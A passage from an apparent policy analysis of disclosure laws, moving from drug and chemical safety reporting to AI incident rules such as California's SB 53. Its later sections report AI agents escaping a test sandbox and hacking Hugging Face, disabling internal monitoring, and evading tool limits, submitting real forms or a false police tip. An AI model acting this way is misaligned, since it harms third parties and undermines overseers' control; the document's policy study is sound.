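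Sentinel also has limits. Insurance records often don't show whether a patient smokes or buys aspirin, and providers enter the diagnoses to justify bills. Doctors may also give a new drug to their sickest patients, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. Random assignment in a trial like APPROVe avoids that problem.

So far Sentinel has been more useful for checking suspicions than for raising them. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, the FDA recently used it to search for unknown side effects of three drugs, including the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, and found no new signals. These drugs may have had no undiscovered harms that Sentinel could detect. But the same paper cites a review in which only 2.9% of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019 were based on studies of whole groups of patients.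 Sentinel's use as a check has also been limited. Among the 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015 in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, only four had a relevant public Sentinel assessment, and none of the four assessments supported the FDA's action.

The 2007 law as a whole has not clearly made the FDA quicker to act. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) compared drugs that the agency approved before and after the law's new safety powers took effect. It counted safety withdrawals, new warnings of the strongest kind, and public safety announcements. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken such a step for 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the agency did act within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The fall is encouraging,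 but these figures cover only drugs whose dangers came to light within five years, so they would exclude a harm like Vioxx's that was still hidden among ordinary heart attacks by then.

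## Penalties, detection and the incentive not to test

A company can comply with section 8(e) by never running the study that would give it something to report. The main objection to forced disclosure is that some companies will choose to learn less if they must reveal whatever they learn. Dranove and Jin, who trace the idea partly to a 1985 paper by the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

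### When a company will pay for a test

Suppose 80 companies each sell a different cleaning fluid, and each fluid has a one in four chance of damaging people's nerves. A company earns $100 million from a fluid that buyers know is safe and $20 million from one they know is harmful. If nobody knows, buyers judge by the odds and the company earns $80 million. A test that shows whether a fluid is harmful costs $10 million for the half of the companies that have their own laboratories and $30 million for the rest. Buyers know all of this, but they can't tell whether a company that reports no result has run a test.

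If disclosure is voluntary, the 40 companies with laboratories test their fluids. Thirty get good results and publish them, and ten get bad results and say nothing. Those ten look the same as the 40 companies that never tested, and the average silent company earns $68 million. A company with a laboratory therefore expects $92 million if it tests (a 75% chance of $100 million and a 25% chance of $68 million). After paying for the test, it keeps $82 million, which is more than the $68 million it would earn without testing. For a company without a laboratory, a test would add $24 million to expected earnings, less than the $30 million it costs.

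Now suppose a law forces companies to publish every result, and nobody breaks it. A company that publishes nothing must not have tested, so it earns $80 million. A company that tests has a 75% chance of earning $100 million and a 25% chance of earning $20 million. That also averages $80 million, but the company has to pay for the test, so no company tests. Even if the test were free, a company would gain nothing on average by testing. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Matthews and Postlewaite's model assumed that testing was free.

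A law that requires companies both to test and to publish gets all the results, at a total cost of $1.6 billion.

| Rule | Companies that test | Safe fluids buyers learn about | Harmful fluids buyers learn about | Harmful results kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

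The example slightly exaggerates the effect. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing still has some value under mandatory disclosure because a company that knows its risk can set a better price. But they also conclude that companies test more when they are allowed to keep bad results to themselves.

The table also shows that buyers learn of no harmful fluids under voluntary disclosure either, which weakens the objection. Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure is that it produces more good news, which helps people buy safe products they would otherwise avoid. In one of their numerical examples, three in four products are of the riskier kind, wary buyers need reassurance, and voluntary disclosure does slightly better. In another, one in five products are of the riskier kind, and mandatory disclosure does better. If companies test less, a law meant to expose hazards loses little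 from the missing good news but may lose more from the missing bad results. Even if a company kept a bad result secret, it might act on it, or a lawyer might find it years later, as happened with DuPont's blood tests.

Less testing can even be beneficial. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers spend too much on gathering information when they may keep quiet, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. In his model, only buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent. An oil company, for instance, would be unlikely to survey a farm before making an offer if it had to tell the farmer what it found. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that Shavell's result depends on seller and buyer knowing equally little at the start. If the seller already knows more, mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal, and voluntary disclosure is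 sometimes better. Chemical makers usually do know more than their customers, so his result gives only limited support for requiring them to disclose.

### Choosing ignorance

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that American law gave chemical makers strong reasons not to test, mainly because of how lawsuits work. To sue over a cancer, a victim must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer doesn't do that research, probably nobody else will, and the victim can't prove the case. If the manufacturer does the research and finds a danger, the victim's lawyers can use it as evidence, and the company may also have to run more tests or accept restrictions on sales. In the mid-1990s a cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million, and competitors selling the same chemical could use the results for free.

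Wagner relied on a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It found no toxicity information for 25% of drugs and drug ingredients, 38% of pesticides and their ingredients, and about 80% of other industrial chemicals. Drugs and pesticides generally needed testing and approval before sale, but most other chemicals did not. More people were presumably exposed to chemicals made in large quantities, but companies had tested these no more often than the rest.

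The survey fits Wagner's argument but can't show how much of the ignorance is due to disclosure laws. A company may skip an expensive test even if it could keep the result secret, and the survey did not compare testing before and after section 8(e) took effect.

No study seems to have measured whether results reporting changed how much research drug companies do. The evidence for chemicals is indirect. Since late 2013, companies have sent ordinary substantial-risk notices about twice as often as before, so section 8(e) has not ended all testing. But few companies send notices, and another law or a customer may have required some of their tests.

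In the drug industry, the objection applies mainly to optional trials. A company can't sell a new drug without testing it, whatever it has to disclose. But American doctors were already prescribing paroxetine to teenagers, so its maker could have earned money from those patients without running any trials in them. A company in that position today would have to post the results of a failed trial, so it may decide not to run one.

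### Requiring tests or making ignorance expensive

One remedy is to make companies test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could control testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure. Drug approval comes closest to that level of control. A missing test is also easier to notice than a hidden result, because the agency knows which tests it required.

A company may still test only what the rule specifies. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to check whether the smoke was toxic. Regulators may also hesitate to demand tests. The EPA could order them under TSCA only if it first found that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people might be exposed, and such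 findings are hard to make without data. By 1989 the EPA had received complete test results for only six chemicals, according to a government audit that Wagner cites.

The other reply is to make companies pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they have been. Buyers then wouldn't need to know the risk. Polinsky and Shavell show that under this rule companies would test just as much whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, because they would want to learn what they were likely to owe. Ordinary negligence law doesn't have this effect, because a manufacturer that takes proper care pays nothing. Even strict liability fails if victims can't prove what made them ill, as Wagner complained.

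She proposed that if a company had not run basic safety tests, the court would presume that its chemical caused the victim's illness unless the company showed otherwise. If it had run them, the victim would still have to prove that the chemical caused the illness. A company that ran a full set of tests and found little risk would be immune, even if later research showed that the chemical was harmful. Companies would get five to ten years' notice.

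The plan would remove the reward for knowing nothing. But Wagner acknowledged that a company that got a worrying result from the basic tests would have little legal reason to investigate further, because one such result would rarely be enough for a victim to win in court.

Wagner also thought juries were already punishing ignorance informally. In 1991 a Texas jury awarded $33.75 million against Merrell Dow, the maker of the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, despite weak evidence that the drug caused birth defects. The jurors had spent more time on the company's poor research than on any other evidence. The Texas Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, and the same combination of ingredients is now sold as Diclegis. Juries are therefore an unreliable substitute for a clear rule, since they may punish a company whose product is safe.

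Other proposals go further. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that courts treat the failure to test as a public nuisance, so that nobody would need to prove an injury. Wagner (2022) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability should force companies to investigate widespread harms they have deliberately left unexamined.

### When hiding pays

A company that already has a bad result and cares only about money will hide it when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is less than the cost of disclosure. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies make this kind of calculation even when the law requires them to disclose.

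Suppose the makers of cleaning fluids must publish their results, but some hide bad ones, and the regulator discovers and publishes one hidden result in five. Buyers now trust silent companies a little more, and a silent company earns $70 million. A company with a bad result would earn $20 million by disclosing it. Hiding it gives the company an 80% chance of earning $50 million more, which is worth $40 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make hiding less profitable on average than disclosing.

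A fine that large still wouldn't produce any disclosures. Companies with laboratories go on testing and hiding what they find if the fine is $30 million. A $250 million fine ends the hiding only because they stop testing, which earns them $80 million, while testing and disclosing honestly would earn them $70 million on average.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, analyse this trade-off more generally, with clinical trials as their main example. Stricter enforcement reduces concealment but also discourages testing. More inspections can do harm even if they cost nothing, partly because the public becomes more trusting when an inspection finds nothing, and companies then profit more from not knowing. They conclude that the best policy may tolerate some concealment. Their model does not include a duty to test, and such a duty would remove much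 of the problem.

### What the fines were worth

DuPont's settlement with the EPA cost it $16.5 million, including the environmental projects. Even if the company had been certain that the EPA would catch it, hiding its findings would have been profitable if that saved it more than $16.5 million. If it had put the chance of being caught at one in two, it would have needed to save only about $8 million.

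The delay made the penalty smaller still. DuPont settled 24 years after the blood tests, so if it could earn 7% a year, it needed to set aside only about $3.3 million in 1981 to pay the whole sum. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, uses company documents that came out in trials to argue that polluting was the best choice for DuPont's shareholders even if the company foresaw the legal liability, because any payment was so far off. An earlier version, Shapira and Zingales (2017), adds that this held even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health. The study is about the decision to pollute, but delay weakens a fine for concealment in the same way.

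Lawsuits cost DuPont far more than the EPA did. Shapira and Zingales note that the company settled litigation over PFOA in February 2017 for about $670 million, roughly 40 times the EPA settlement. That sum can't simply be counted as a cost of concealment, because it was for harm to people, not for failing to report. If DuPont had disclosed its findings in the 1980s, it might have faced lawsuits sooner, or it might have cut its emissions and had fewer people to compensate.

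The fines for missing trial results are even less of a threat. By April 2026 the FDA had sent eight formal notices, about one for every 375 of the more than 3,000 suspect trials. A company that ignored a notice for a year after the 30-day grace period would owe up to about $3.7 million at the original rates. Multiplying that by the chance of a notice gives an expected fine of about $10,000. A company that posted its results within the 30 days would owe at most $10,000, for an expected fine of less than $30. By comparison, GSK earned $55 million in 2002 from paroxetine prescriptions for young people with mood disorders.

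These figures are rough, and the true expected fine has so far been zero. Companies also have other reasons to comply, such as the risk of making a false statement to the FDA when they apply to sell a drug. But the comparison does show that trial law is weak because detection almost never leads to a penalty, even though anyone can look up a registered trial and see that its results are missing.

Companies may also fail to report without making this calculation. The Elementis official who decided not to report the chromium study never looked at the statute, and Duchesnay seems simply not to have finished an online form. According to research Wagner cites, managers who put off a costly decision can expect to have changed jobs by the time the consequences arrive. Even a large fine will hardly worry them if the company pays it decades later.

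### How the concealments came to light

The chance of detection depends heavily on people outside the regulator, as the main cases in this history show.

| What the company had not disclosed | How it came out | Roughly how long it took |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont's tests of workers' blood | A lawyer suing the company obtained them and sent them to the EPA | 20 years |
| Elementis's lung cancer study | A newspaper reported it, and the EPA then issued a subpoena | 4 years |
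| Thousands of older chemical studies | Companies searched their own files under the EPA's amnesty | Up to 15 years |
| GSK's plan to limit publication of its paroxetine trials | A medical journal revealed it, three months before New York sued | 5 to 6 years |
| GSK's analysis of heart risks from rosiglitazone | Outside scientists analysed trials in a register that a settlement had created | 9 months |
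| British deaths linked to Oraflex | A medical journal published them | 3 months |

Regulators' routine inspections did not uncover the finding in any of these cases. We can't use the table to estimate how likely detection is, because it leaves out every concealment that is still secret. It probably also over-represents harms with identifiable victims. DuPont's neighbours knew they lived beside a chemical plant and could hire a lawyer, but someone who gets cancer from an ingredient in a carpet may never suspect the carpet. Companies can also settle a lawsuit before its documents become public.

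The table includes no company employees, although some of them knew about each finding. An employee could have told the authorities years before a lawyer or journalist did, which would have mattered most in the DuPont case. TSCA protects employees who go to the EPA, but protection from dismissal doesn't make up for a damaged career. Dahm and colleagues point to the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money recovered. That share would have been about $1 million to $3 million of DuPont's $10.25 million penalty, but at most $7,500 of the $25,000 that Lilly paid over Oraflex, so such rewards depend on large fines. Employees also can't report a study that the company never ran, and a company that fears its staff will report the results has another reason not to run it. Whistleblower rewards therefore work best alongside a duty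 to test.

An amnesty doesn't discourage testing in this way, because it covers studies that companies have already done. It also gives companies a reason to report, at little cost to the regulator. The EPA charged $6,000 for each animal study disclosed under its amnesty, so a company that would otherwise have faced a $1 million penalty had reason to come forward if it thought the chance of detection was above 0.6%. But the EPA could forgive only its own penalties. DuPont joined the audit but still withheld its findings on PFOA, which exposed it to lawsuits from thousands of neighbours, and no agreement with the EPA could settle those lawsuits.

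## What AI developers must report today

An AI company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty under American law to tell anyone. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that no general federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous capabilities or deceptive models that have not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws cover some of the consequences. All 50 states require companies to tell people about leaks of certain personal data. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

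None of these laws applies to a company merely because its model did something dangerous in a test. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. All frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The key words below come from the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

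| Kind of incident | Key words | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm from a risk of the gravest kind |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Death or bodily injury |
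| Deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

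The first three kinds of incident resemble adverse events, because the developer reports only after harm has occurred. The drug rule is broader, because a company must report a death even if it doesn't think its drug was the cause. If hackers steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and nobody gets hurt, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft, even though anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

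Only the fourth kind works like section 8(e), because it can make a misalignment finding reportable before anyone is harmed. It exempts deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often test whether a model will deceive them, and without the exemption they might have to report every test in which it did.

The developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those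 from the public.

Large developers must also report on models they use only inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries could include findings that don't amount to an incident. But a summary may leave out most of what the company's researchers saw, and a developer that has made no new assessment has nothing to summarise.

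The public sees neither the incident reports nor the summaries. SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law, on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until the first one is published, outsiders can't tell how many reports the state has received, if any. Because there are so few frontier developers, Cal OES may also find it hard to describe an incident in detail without revealing which developer was involved.

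A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its seriousness. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. Smaller developers must also report, but they face no fine under this law if they don't. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on any investigation. The law does not entitle employees who report to a share of any penalty the developer pays.

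### Findings that a developer must publish

SB 53 does make some dangerous capability findings public, but through a different duty. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The duty applies whatever the tests found, as with results reporting for drug trials, but here the developer chooses the tests. The law also requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

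An early dispute showed a weakness of letting developers write their own standards. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 because the company's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and OpenAI did not appear to have used them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not.

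*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but a company can gain from vague wording in a document it drafts and has to obey.

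### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of SB 53 so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to pursue a task with little human direction. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages.

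The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a computer that could reach the internet, according to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

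Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It shut down the attack and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The agents had opened five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, datasets and applications it hosts.

In its announcement on 21 July, OpenAI named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said a more capable unreleased model had also taken part. A day earlier, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. In a longer report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its experimental models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.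 It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

OpenAI therefore told the public a good deal, and nothing suggests that it knew about the attack and kept quiet while Hugging Face searched for the culprit. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so the case can't show what OpenAI would have disclosed if Hugging Face had never noticed it.

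### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The break-in clearly falls outside the first three kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it hurts someone or is part of a catastrophe.

The deception clause is harder to apply. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a sandbox is part of the behaviour a hacking test is meant to provoke. A prosecutor could answer that the company asked its agents to hack a practice target, not to defeat its own controls.

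OpenAI has two better arguments. First, the clause requires "deceptive techniques", and an agent can get past a control by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone. Second, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and opening five datasets is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. The second is open to doubt, because hundreds of agents that can break into a company unprompted might do much worse at a hospital or a power station. But the developer decides first whether its own finding meets the test, as Elementis did with its cancer study.

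Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is unfinished. Industry had resisted an earlier bill of his, which the governor vetoed, and he softened SB 53 before it passed. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the governor's office would not have had to tell the public. KQED pointed out that no state or federal official could tell how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

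Laws elsewhere are somewhat stricter. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to health, property or the environment.

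A voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025 and OpenAI signed, adds deadlines. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The five-day rule is the most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since a cybersecurity breach can be serious without injuring anyone. It is less clear how the rule applies to an attack that began in an internal test in the United States.

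### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two general laws. He alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safety practices. He also argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

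The complaint's most important allegation for a disclosure law is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the others may have been trivial, and a company and a prosecutor can easily disagree about what counts as losing control. But the total came to light only because the state was investigating. Bonta's office opened its inquiry in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, more than two months after Hugging Face's announcement.

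OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the industry.

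Pusateri was right that OpenAI was not alone, as Anthropic's disclosures show. His statement did not explain the gap between 27 incidents and 80.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but having to change its practices and give up profits is probably the greater threat to OpenAI.

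Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's publications. He cited its early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that a frank account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, helps prevent the next incident but is just as useful to a plaintiff. Developers can limit the material available for prosecutors to quote by publishing less.

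The October finding is also a better candidate for SB 53's deception clause than the Hugging Face attack, because the agents involved were doing ordinary work inside the company, not taking part in a test. OpenAI would have had to report the finding to the state if the agents used deception and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether OpenAI reported it is confidential.

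Other states have applied pressure without a disclosure law. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI over the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

### What Anthropic disclosed

After the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scanned about 141,000 of its own transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three cases. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January.

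Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

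Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four types of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal and that it had told the White House and each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

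Two of the agencies identified themselves. The State Department said a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder, and criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report the incident.

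| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into a real system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Submitted visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| Sent a false tip to the police | July | Late September | Early October |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the false tip. A detective could have spent those two months following a false lead. Anthropic told the police within about two weeks of finding the tip, so a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery, like SB 53's, would hardly have helped. Section 8(e) deals with this problem by holding a company responsible for what a prudent person in its position should have known. Under SB 53, the deadline starts when the developer actually discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely reads its transcripts has less to report.

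As far as Anthropic's published accounts show, SB 53 did not require it to report any of these cases, because none caused an injury or a catastrophe. The link-shortening comes closest to the deception clause, since Claude was evading a limit its developer had set, but it would be hard to argue that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic therefore disclosed the cases largely voluntarily, and it searched far more of its records than SB 53 required. Outsiders can't read the transcripts, so they still have to trust the company's judgement of which incidents were minor.

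### What the federal government asked for in October

Anthropic told the White House about these incidents on 9 October, and the Super Intelligence Force responded the same day. President Trump had recently set up this task force on advanced AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". The task force's leaders said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement and noted that it included no means of enforcement or penalties.

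The statement also left out most of what a disclosure duty needs. It did not define an incident or set a number of hours for "immediately". The leaders based their demand on national security and referred to a memorandum that AI companies had signed in September. Trump has called the memorandum "morally binding", which suggests it is not legally binding.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

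The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supplied some of the missing definitions. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices. The last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

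The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. Those measures must limit the agent's task or keep humans in charge. The definition applies whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker plants hidden instructions that make an agent steal files, the theft is a cybersecurity incident, and the agencies would not treat it as primarily a control incident.

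A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If someone had noticed the mistaken internet connection in Anthropic's tests before Claude used it, that would have been a near miss. This resembles the malfunction rule for medical devices.

The table applies SB 53 and the guidance to real and invented events.

| Event | Must a developer report it under SB 53? | Control incident under the federal guidance? |
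|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
| Agents inside a company disable its monitoring | Only if they use deception and catastrophe becomes materially more likely | Yes |
| A model sends the police a false tip during a test | No | Probably |
| A tester spots an unintended internet connection before any agent uses it | No | No, but a near miss |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No | No |
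| A test shows that a model could help someone build a biological weapon | No | No |

The guidance covers far more misalignment findings than SB 53, but developers can ignore it without penalty. The word "significant" also leaves room for judgement, much as "substantial" does in section 8(e). The agencies have left a system for scoring severity to future work. The last row shows the biggest gap for a law about hazards. Neither text treats a dangerous capability finding as an incident, because the model has done only what its testers asked. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to summarise the finding publicly when it released the model, or confidentially to the state if it used the model only internally.

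NIST is still working on the subject. On 2 November it published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The areas it lists for further work include sharing information about incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what.

SB 53 can give federal guidance legal force in an unusual way. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are roughly as strict as California's, or stricter, even if it doesn't require any report to the state. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but if it breaks the federal standard, it violates California law. A developer would have little reason to choose a standard that required much more reporting, though one that already reported everything to the federal government might do so to avoid duplicate work.

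### The bills in Congress

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced on 25 June 2026, would fill the gap in the reporting of dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to report them, along with security breaches and safety incidents, to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery. The Commerce Department would pass the most serious incidents to leaders of Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

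Under the bill, the department would decide which models to cover and, after consulting developers and other experts, set the reporting thresholds. It could then adjust the thresholds as models change. But the EPA had similar freedom to interpret section 8(e), and its guidance created the exemption that allowed Elementis to withhold its study.

Senators have been negotiating a different kind of law, which would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the draft, which would also make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let companies challenge a block in court. A regulator with that power would be more like the FDA than the EPA, because developers would have a strong reason to satisfy it before selling anything.

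The draft would also override state AI laws. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and they had not settled who would run the safety tests. They had published no text by 14 September. If the final version overrode California's SB 53 without imposing its own reporting duty, developers would no longer have to tell the state about even the few incidents that SB 53 covers.

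## How a duty to report dangerous capabilities and misalignment could be built

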